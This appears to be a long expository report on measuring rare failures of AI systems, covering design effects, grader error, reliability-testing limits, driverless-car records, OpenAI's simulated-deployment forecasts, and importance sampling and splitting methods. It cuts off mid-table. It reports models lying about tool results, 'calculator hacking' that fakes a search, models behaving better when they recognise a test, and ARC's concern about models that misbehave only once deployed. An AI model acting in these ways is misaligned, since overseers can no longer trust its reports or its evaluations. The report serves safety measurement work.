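When test items are not independent, the usual reason is that they resemble each other. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems that researchers had generated from templates by varying the details. A small language model answered sets of 100 problems. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. The usual 95% interval was about as wide in both cases, so with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

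Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which grouping raises the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of items from each source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items from the same source. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten variants of each give a design effect of about 7.7, and 100 problems are worth about 13 independent ones. If 300 clean safety tests consisted of ten rewordings each of 30 harmful requests, with the same correlation, they would be worth about 39 tests. The upper bound would rise from 1% to about 7%. This is a rough conversion, since the correlation for rare failures could be quite different from that for mathematics.

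Grouping matters less when results within a group are weakly correlated. For coding tasks from the same software project, ρ was about 0.04, and 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the interval to match, which brought coverage for the grouped mathematics problems back to between 93% and 98%. Resampling the templates within the test set gave coverage of only 85% with ten templates, because a test with few sources contains little information about how much sources differ.

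A count of failures also applies only to the version tested. If a developer runs 300 clean tests on each of ten successive versions, only the last 300 of these 3,000 tests were run on the version on sale. To use the others, the developer needs an argument that the changes between versions did not matter. Failure rates can also change while the model stays the same. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 paper from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared weekly rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. For a typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in service than between one model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain part of the variation.

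A model can pass a test with no failures and still fail in use if the test inputs differ from what users send. OpenAI tests new models on "challenging prompts", which are real requests on which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent crime, but Williams and colleagues counted about 11 such answers per 100,000 in real ChatGPT traffic. Both results can be correct because the challenging prompts were not a random sample of what people ask.

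### When the grader makes more errors than the model

Nobody can read three million answers, so developers use another AI model to grade them. Suppose a chatbot fails on one answer in a million, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand. That would be a good grader by most standards. In 10 million answers, it would catch 9 of the 10 failures but also flag about 10,000 harmless answers. The measured failure rate would be about one in a thousand, a thousand times too high, and fewer than one in a thousand flagged answers would be a real failure.

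In principle the testers can correct for this. If s is the share of true failures that the grader catches and a is its false alarm rate, then

flagged share = s × p + a × (1 − p)

and they can solve for p. But they would need to know a extremely well. If they know only that it lies between 0.09% and 0.11%, the number of false alarms could be anywhere from 9,000 to 11,000, and the 9 real failures disappear in that range. Grading more answers doesn't help, because the false alarms grow in proportion.

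People could reread the 10,009 flagged answers, but if they wrongly confirm 1% of the false alarms, they will count about 100 false failures alongside the 9 real ones. The review has to be much more accurate than the grader, and it cannot find the failure that the grader missed.

Missed failures also weaken a clean result. If the grader catches only half of them, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n, and 300 clean tests support only the claim that the rate is below 2%. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, a clean result is no evidence about that kind.

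### The limits of testing ultra-reliable software

Engineers can measure failure probabilities down to about one in 10,000 with random tests that match real use, and they have done so for the protection system of a nuclear reactor. Testing to aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour is impractical, because by the rule of three it would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying a single aircraft. Thirty years without a failure in the fleet from the earlier aviation example, a total of 90 million flight hours, would support a claim of only one in 30 million per hour, and the aircraft would be retired by then.

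Butler and Finelli made this argument at NASA in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and considered two ways around it. One is a reliability growth model, in which engineers fix faults as they find them, record how the time between failures lengthens, and project the trend. Butler and Finelli concluded that such models still require an excessive amount of testing.

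Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and run them together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But versions written by different teams can fail on the same difficult inputs. If just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, the joint failure rate is a thousand times higher. Confirming that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as confirming the original claim. The same doubt applies when a developer uses one AI model to catch another's mistakes.

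Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit with Bayesian reasoning. Suppose a system has run for t hours without failing, and beforehand every failure rate seemed equally likely. The chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is

t / (t + s)

If s equals t, this probability is one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand, and its record doesn't justify confidence about the next billion. Littlewood and Strigini also found that combining test results with evidence about a system's structure and the quality of its engineering raises the level of reliability that assessors can support, but not nearly enough. Two decades later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled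 that the requirement of fewer than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper.

The limit applies to AI regardless of the unit of measurement. To support a claim that the yearly probability of an accident is below 1 in 5,000 from its record alone, a company would need about 15,000 years of unchanged use without an accident.

Defenders of reliability testing do not dispute the arithmetic. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the UK Ministry of Defence, concedes that the methods will not suit all software and that no standard is likely to require them. But it argues that neglecting them where they are suitable means missing chances to reduce risk. Many useful reliability claims are modest enough to test. For example, a control that must work 9,999 times in 10,000 can be tested in a few weeks if each test takes a minute.

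### What prior evidence can add

The other reply is that testers usually know something about a system before they test it. They may know how the developer built it, how similar systems have performed and what inspections found. A Bayesian analysis can include this knowledge in the prior, but most experts don't know enough to honestly specify a complete prior distribution.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. The assessor states one or two beliefs, and the method then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with them. Say an assessor is 90% sure that a system's failure probability is no more than one in a million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below one in 10,000. The worst case puts the 90% exactly at one in a million and the other 10% just above one in 10,000, where a bad system has the best chance of passing the tests. After n clean tests, the belief that the system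 meets the target is

0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ]

This reaches 95% confidence after about 7,500 failure-free tests, compared with 30,000 under the rule of three. The prior evidence therefore cuts the number of tests by three quarters, if the 90% is justified. It does not remove the limit on testing ultra-reliable software. If the target failure probability is one in a billion and the assessor is 90% sure that the true probability is no more than a tenth of that, about 830 million failure-free tests are still needed.

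*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) argues that a Bayesian assessment of software reliability need not assume that test results are independent.

In a related method called imprecise probability, analysts use a set of plausible priors instead of a single one and report the range of answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* applies this method to chatbots and links related kinds of task, so that results on Python code can inform the estimate for C++.

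Estimates of the failure rate can stay far apart when testing finds no failures. Suppose one expert expects a failure rate of 0.1% and another expects 10%, and each gives that opinion the weight of ten tests. After 300 tests without a failure, the first expects 0.003% and the second 0.3%. Both estimates have fallen by a factor of 31, but the second is still a hundred times the first, and that ratio would shrink only if a test found a failure.

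The method also assumes that each task begins in a fresh session, with no memory of earlier tasks. Agents that carry information from task to task, as AISI's did through GitHub, need a different statistical model.

### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have the clearest record of exposure of any AI system, because companies count the miles they drive. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far these cars would have to drive to show they were safe. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

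Estimating the death rate to within 20% takes much more driving. The relative error of a count is about 1.96 divided by the square root of the count, so the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would mean 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving for the hundred cars.

Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. Its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, and in both another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. The exact 95% confidence interval for a count of two is 0.24 to 7.2, or 0.19 to 5.7 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The rate for human drivers is well inside that range, so the count is compatible with Waymo's cars being several times safer than human drivers or several times more dangerous.

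Leaving out both crashes because other drivers caused them would give zero deaths in 127 million miles, and an upper bound of 2.4 deaths per 100 million miles. That is still more than twice the human rate, which includes deaths that other drivers caused. If both crashes count, Waymo would need about 580 million miles in total, with no further deaths, to bring its upper bound below the human rate of 1.09.

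Injuries are more common than deaths, so it takes fewer miles to tell whether a fleet causes fewer of them than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock put the human rate at 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or about 98 over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet half as dangerous would have about 49, with an interval from 36 to 65, entirely below the human figure. Waymo's researchers have reported far fewer injury crashes than they estimate for human drivers in the same areas. Deaths may not fall in the same proportion, because fatal crashes differ from those that cause minor injuries.

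Even this record has the faults described above. Waymo kept updating its software as the miles accumulated. Its taxis drive mostly on city streets in a few places, while the national death rate includes deaths on fast rural roads and in crashes involving drunk drivers.

### Simulating a deployment before release

Driverless cars build up their record after they reach the road, but OpenAI has tried to get a similar record for chatbots before release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, June 2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues describe a method that replays old conversations. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model then writes the next answer. An AI grader checks these answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and OpenAI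 uses the share flagged by the grader to forecast how often the new model will misbehave. After release, the same grader checks the model's real answers.

Simulating real conversations addresses the unrepresentative inputs of ordinary tests. It also makes tests harder for the model to recognise, which matters because a model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation came from a test, it answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests.

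The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The researchers tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool results. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. By then the model was in use, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for two earlier models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, were retrospective.

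Here are six of the 20 categories for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Category | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

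The simulation's most favourable result was in predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Among categories of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded GPT-5.4 forecast. The two methods differed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five, which would happen once in 32 times if each were a coin toss. Three of the five concerned extremism, where no model had failed on any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts could not indicate a direction.

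The simulation did not beat the much simpler forecast that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the old one. It was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66, where a value below 0.05 would have counted as evidence in its favour). OpenAI emphasises that the simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

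Across all the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate would stay the same as GPT-5.2's would have been wrong by only a factor of three.

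To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so that only the simulated environment differed from real use. Most of the largest errors remained, which suggests that they came from the simulation's software and tools rather than from changes in what users asked. The researchers estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect simulated environment. They have since fixed one suspected cause, a difference in how the simulation generated answers.

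Coding agents use tools that read and alter files, so another AI model has to imitate those tools. In a test on 120,000 internal coding sessions, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This suggests the imitation was realistic, but the test did not check the forecasts.

Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent auditor could therefore use WildChat to roughly estimate how often common kinds of misbehaviour occur.

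The comparisons all use the same grader before and after release, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders "may be imperfect". A grader that wrongly flags the same harmless answers both times would make a forecast look accurate even if the true rate were much lower. For a category measured at 4 per 100,000, a false alarm rate of one in 25,000 answers could account for the whole figure.

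The researchers also looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and found none. With about 700,000 conversations, they calculated that they would have detected any new kind occurring in at least 0.00286% of answers, or about one in 35,000. At that rate they would expect 20 cases, with about a 0.5% chance of seeing fewer than ten. The calculation assumes that the automated search never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from a retrospective check, which showed that the search would have found calculator hacking, a relatively common behaviour in GPT-5.1, before that model's release.

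OpenAI says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could deliberately sample conversations in which failures are more likely and then correct for the bias.

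## How can failures too rare to count be measured by sampling?

Williams and colleagues' suggestion is based on importance sampling, which analysts in finance and manufacturing used on rare events long before anyone tried it on language models.

### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Say p(x) is the chance of an outcome x in ordinary use, where x can be a query, an answer or both. The testers build an altered distribution in which failures are common, and q(x) is the chance of the same outcome there. They draw n outcomes from the altered distribution and compute

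estimated failure probability = [w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)] / n

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The weight w undoes the alteration, so an outcome that turns up a thousand times too often counts for a thousandth. On average the estimate equals the true failure probability, provided the altered distribution can produce every failure that ordinary use can.

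Suppose a chatbot fails on one query in 10,000, and testers find an altered distribution in which 10% of samples are failures. In the ideal case, every failure is a thousand times more common there, so each gets a weight of 0.001. Among 1,000 samples, the testers see about 100 failures with a total weight of 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0001, the true failure rate.

The typical error of this estimate, as a share of the true value, is √(0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000)), or about 9.5%. Ordinary sampling needs about 1.1 million queries for the same accuracy.

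The testers don't need to know the failure probability in advance, but they do need p(x) and q(x) for each sample. They can calculate both for a language model's answers. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability, which anyone with full access to the model can look up. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

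### Unequal weights and missed failures

Now suppose the chatbot's failures are of two kinds, leaks of private data and dangerous drug doses, each with a probability of one in 20,000. The altered distribution produces leaks in almost 10% of samples but dangerous doses in only one in 10,000. A leak then has a weight of about 0.0005, and a dangerous dose a weight of 0.5.

About 90% of the time, 1,000 samples include no dangerous dose, and the estimate comes out near 0.00005, half the true value. If one does appear, the estimate jumps to about 0.00055, more than five times the true value. The estimate is still correct on average, but the 1,000 samples now give the precision of about 4,000 ordinary ones instead of 1.1 million.

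The testers would usually not notice the error. They would see about 100 leaks with equal weights, and the standard formula would give them a 95% interval of roughly 0.00004 to 0.00006, which excludes the true value. The effective sample size, a common diagnostic that falls when a few weights dominate, would also look normal, because the large weights belong to failures that never appeared in the sample.

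If the altered distribution cannot produce dangerous doses, the estimate will be half the true value even with unlimited sampling. The usual precaution is to draw some samples, say a tenth, from the original distribution. This caps every weight at 10 and makes it possible to sample the missing failures. But in a test of 1,000 samples, only 100 would come from the original distribution, and a dangerous dose would turn up among them in only about one test in 200.

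In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) call this problem under-coverage and explain why language models are also prone to unstable weights. The weight of an answer is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the alteration makes every token of one 100-token answer 5% more likely and every token of another 5% less likely, their weights differ by a factor of about 22,000.

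### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same query can get a refusal on one try and a harmful answer on another. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a sampled response to it shows the behaviour being tested for. Most safety tests sample each query only once or a few times, which is too few to distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1 in 1,000.

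In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Angell, Singhal and colleagues measured how much such tests miss. They took 313 harmful requests from the public benchmark StrongREJECT, with no jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat safety training), and sampled 10,000 answers to each from five small open-weight models released in 2024 and 2025. An AI judge scored every answer from 0 to 1, with 0.75 or more counted as harmful. For comparison, they also generated one answer per request by always taking the most probable token.

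| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when sampled once | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B with up to about 1,000 samples per request, but more beyond that.

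The last column includes a request if even one of its 10,000 answers was flagged as harmful, which makes the column easy to misread and sensitive to the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would put 63% of requests in that column even if the model never failed. For Olmo-3-7B, the judge flagged no answers to 82% of the requests, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. Its error rate may have been higher on the other models.

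Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. For each model, they built several altered versions that give harmful answers more often but otherwise stay close to the original. They compared these versions on a tenth of the requests and kept the one likely to give estimates that vary least.

Estimates from 500 to 1,000 samples of the altered model generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This 10- to 20-fold reduction is useful, though far smaller than the thousandfold reduction in the ideal example. On harmless but leading questions, where the unwanted behaviour was flattery or made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rarest.

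The brute-force check has little power below about one in 10,000. If one of 10,000 sampled answers to a request is harmful, the exact 95% interval for the probability of a harmful answer runs from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800, and the comparison left out requests with no harmful answers. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as an elicitation probability of five in a trillion for one request to Phi-4, and nobody could sample enough answers to check that estimate.

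Small changes in wording can also greatly change the elicitation probability. Angell and colleagues had another AI model, Grok-3, paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat the safety training. One request had an elicitation probability of 0.02% on Qwen2.5-7B, while its most harmful paraphrase had a probability of 45%. The elicitation probability for a single wording is therefore a poor estimate of the failure probability in use, which is the average elicitation probability over the usage distribution.

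If one query in 10,000 has an elicitation probability of 1% and all the others have zero, the overall failure probability is one in a million. But a random test set of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of the dangerous ones, and the testers would then estimate a failure probability of zero, however well they measured each query. A method that looks only for rare answers or only for rare queries can miss the other kind. Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst case among queries they had not tested, but that requires extrapolation as well as sampling.

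### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

Another technique, called splitting or subset simulation, does not need the probability of each answer. It needs a score that shows how close each attempt came to the failure. The method divides a rare event into a series of less rare ones:

P(failure) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(A₆ given A₅)

Here A₁ to A₆ are increasingly severe events, each containing the next, and A₆ is the failure. If each step has a probability of one in ten, the failure has a probability of one in a million.

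Suppose a chatbot sometimes gets stuck and writes tens of thousands of words. The testers send it 1,000 random queries and keep the 100 with the longest answers. The shortest of those 100 answers sets the first threshold. The testers then make small random changes to the 100 queries until they have 1,000 again, accepting a change only if the answer still passes the threshold. The changes must follow rules that preserve the relative probabilities of the qualifying queries. The longest 10% of the new answers set the second threshold in the same way, and the process repeats.

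Six steps take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 queries. An ordinary sample of that size would have about a 0.5% chance of containing at least one failure of this kind.

If the queries at each step were independent, each step would have an error of about 9.5%, and the six together about 23%. The real error is larger because the new queries resemble the ones they came from. Test questions generated from a few templates have the same problem.

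Splitting also depends on severe failures developing from milder ones. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent whose tool calls delete important data. This outcome is yes-or-no, so testers would have to invent a score for how close an attempt came to it. If that score instead rises as the agent's behaviour becomes odd but harmless, the search will favour harmless behaviour over attempts that come closer to deleting data.

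### RareTrap

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents RareTrap, which applies splitting to models that outsiders can only query. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. They looked for answers of at least 20,000 tokens and, in the open-weight models, for answers that were almost entirely repetitive. These failures waste computing time but are not severe harms.

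The queries are strings of 40 tokens. A small language model, called the surrogate, provides a map of how tokens relate to one another, and the testers use random numbers to pick points on that map. This gives them a precisely defined distribution that they can search in small steps, though its queries have little in common with what people type into a chatbot.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the longest 10% of answers had at least 878 tokens. Among answers to variants of those queries, the longest 10% had at least 1,719 tokens, and at the next step the threshold was 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of answers reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated probability of an answer that long is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000, and the estimate took 3,700 queries. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimated probability was 1.3%. In nearly all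 of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

With the same surrogate, the chance of an overlong answer from the open-weight models ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. In 16 of the 40 tests on open-weight models, the failure was common enough to measure with the first 200 queries, without splitting.

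Changing the surrogate changed the results by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced overlong answers to 54.5% of queries built from its own token map and 0.93% of those built from another model's. Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures" and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. The probabilities can show which of two models gets stuck more often on the same strange inputs, but an operator could not multiply them by daily traffic to predict the number of failures.

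Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with ordinary sampling in four settings, and the average of five runs fell inside the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those checks covered.

### Finding an example or extrapolating without one

Wu and Hilton (2024) first posed the general problem for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They drew inputs at random, kept the model's output fixed for each input, and asked how often a particular token would be the most probable next one. The models were tiny, with one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code.

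Such small models take little compute to run, so Wu and Hilton could measure the true probabilities by brute force, with 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and distribution. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs. Even the brute-force measurements are imprecise for the rarest tokens, because a token with a probability of one in a billion appears about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, and the exact 95% interval for a count of four is about 1 to 10.

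The importance sampling methods searched for inputs that made the model produce the token, then weighted them to correct for how much the search over-represented them. Activation extrapolation doesn't need to find such an input. Its simplest version records how far the token's score falls below the highest-scoring token's on ordinary inputs, fits a bell curve to those gaps, and uses the curve to estimate the probability that the gap closes.

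A more elaborate version records the model's internal state just before it chooses a token, splits each state into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 recorded states yield over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The calculation assumes the two parts vary independently.

Importance sampling performed best, followed by recombining internal states. The bell curve did barely better than giving the same well-chosen number for every token. Methods that search for examples have a weakness in principle. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular output is practically impossible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

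Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which worries about a model that behaves well in tests but misbehaves when it sees signs that it has been deployed. If no tester can find the input that triggers the misbehavior, importance sampling will return zero. This is why the team found activation extrapolation more promising, even though importance sampling had performed better. The team explained in ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* that it did not try more advanced sampling methods, which might have widened the gap.

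### Scoring estimates that can be zero

Comparing such methods requires a way to score them, and the choice can decide the winner. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability t to the estimate e:

loss = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero whenever it finds no failure, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known true probabilities.

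Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those true probabilities when a method is used in practice. They propose a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user set how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They used Wu and Hilton's benchmark to compare the earlier methods with a new one that applies splitting to the model's internal states.

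When the penalties for overestimates and underestimates were about equal, splitting beat all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the penalty for underestimates was much larger, recombination did best, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. The importance sampling methods often returned zero for those tokens.

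A regulator would usually rather have an estimate that is too high than one that is too low. But an upward bias of unknown size is a poor safety margin, since nobody can tell whether it inflates the estimate by a factor of two or a hundred. An estimate with no known bias, plus a stated margin, would be easier to check.

### Methods from 2026

Failures are easier to find if they cluster. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested models on school maths problems from nine templates, each with about 100,000 variants. They let each model answer a problem several times and counted a failure only when the majority answer was wrong, which filters out occasional slips. On one template, 82% of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a certain fraction in the problem was 2/7.

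The method exploits this by sampling some problems, noting which names and numbers appear in the failures, making those more common, and repeating the process ten times. Importance sampling from the final mix then estimates the failure rate over all variants. The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a majority vote over 16 answers, on a template where one number accounted for 81% of failures. With four answers, the failures on that template were more scattered and the saving was only 6%. On templates where a model failed often, there was sometimes no saving.

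Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The rates that Kim and colleagues measured precisely were mostly between 0.01% and 0.1%, ten to a hundred times the five-nines failure rate. They left out combinations of model and template that produced too few failures to support an estimate. Where a million samples contained no failure, they could give only an exact upper bound of 0.00053%, which comes from counting and would be the same without importance sampling.

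*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a form of splitting to unfinished answers. The model starts many answers to the same query, and at intervals the method groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure. It copies answers in the sparse groups that seem more likely to fail and drops some in the crowded ones. If it makes ten copies of an answer, each copy gets a tenth of the original's weight, so the total weight stays correct. Poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

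The savings are small so far. The best version was twice as efficient as ordinary sampling at estimating the probability of a toxic ending to a children's story, which was about one in 80,000 in a reference estimate from a million samples. A version that grouped partial answers only by how toxic they were so far was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

Another advantage of the method is that testers can reuse its answers if they change the definition of a failure, because all the answers come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity after sampling, their better estimates stayed within about 3% of the reference value. An estimate from Angell and colleagues' method, which had concentrated on the old definition, was 58% off.

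Liu and colleagues also report that Angell and colleagues' method was wrong by 31% to 129% on three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B. But in two of those categories, the altered model produced harmful answers less often than the original did. Importance sampling can hardly work under those conditions, so the errors may come from how Liu and colleagues set up the method.

Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often. A penalty holds the copy back when the weights become unstable. Unlike Angell and colleagues' approach, this does not require examples of the failure to begin with, which matters when nobody has seen one.

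The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, in GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters. Some events were defined by whether chosen tokens appeared in the output. For those with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, about 95% of estimates for the rarest events fell within a factor of 16 of the true probability. That is precise enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but hardly enough to show compliance with a limit.

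### What brute force has confirmed

| Study | Access needed | Source of randomness | Lowest probability tested | Check against brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Full access to the model | Inputs | 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 billion inputs per model and distribution |
| Parulekar and Liu | Internal states | Inputs | 10⁻⁹ | Wu and Hilton's benchmark |
| Angell and colleagues | Full access to the model | Outputs | About 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 answers per query |
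| Kim and colleagues | Queries and answers only | Mainly inputs | About 10⁻⁴ | A billion draws from stored answers |
| Liu and colleagues | Internal states | Outputs | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About a million answers |
| Yang and colleagues | Full access to the model | Outputs | 10⁻⁹ | Separate reference probability for each event |
| Eshra and colleagues | Queries and answers only | Mainly inputs | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ (estimate) | Agreement in four settings |

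Estimates as low as one in a billion have been checked only in small models, and only for events that a computer can recognise without error, such as a particular token. For harmful answers from modern chatbots, brute force has confirmed estimates only down to about one in 10,000. At a million queries a day, a failure that likely would happen about a hundred times a day, so the operator could find it by ordinary counting.

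None of the seven studies validated an estimate against a severe harm in real use. Angell and colleagues came closest, because their failures were answers to harmful requests. But the requests came from a benchmark instead of real traffic, an AI judge decided what was harmful, and nobody checked whether an answer would have helped someone cause damage. Their models also answered single questions without extended reasoning or tools. An agent that works for hours produces much longer outputs, which makes the weights harder to keep stable.

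A company could run a better test by using importance sampling to estimate how often a new model will misbehave on a sample of real conversations, then counting the cases after release, as OpenAI did with its simulated deployments. The estimate would still be wrong if the simulated tools differed from the real ones. Even this test would be slow for the rarest failures. A chatbot with a million queries a day would take almost three years, on average, to produce one failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per query.

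## When do normal and lognormal models understate extreme harm?

Sampling can estimate how often a system fails, but some failures do far more harm than others, and the worst may do more than any on record. Analysts estimate the probability of such extreme failures by fitting a probability distribution to recorded losses and extending it to larger ones. Distributions that fit the same records can give vastly different probabilities for losses beyond the recorded range.

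Suppose the median cost of a company's AI failures is $10,000 and the 99th percentile is $1 million, so one failure in 100 costs more than that. Three analysts each fit a different distribution to those two points. The first uses a normal distribution. The second uses a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss is normally distributed. The third uses a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a given loss falls as a fixed power of that loss.

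| Loss above | Normal | Lognormal | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
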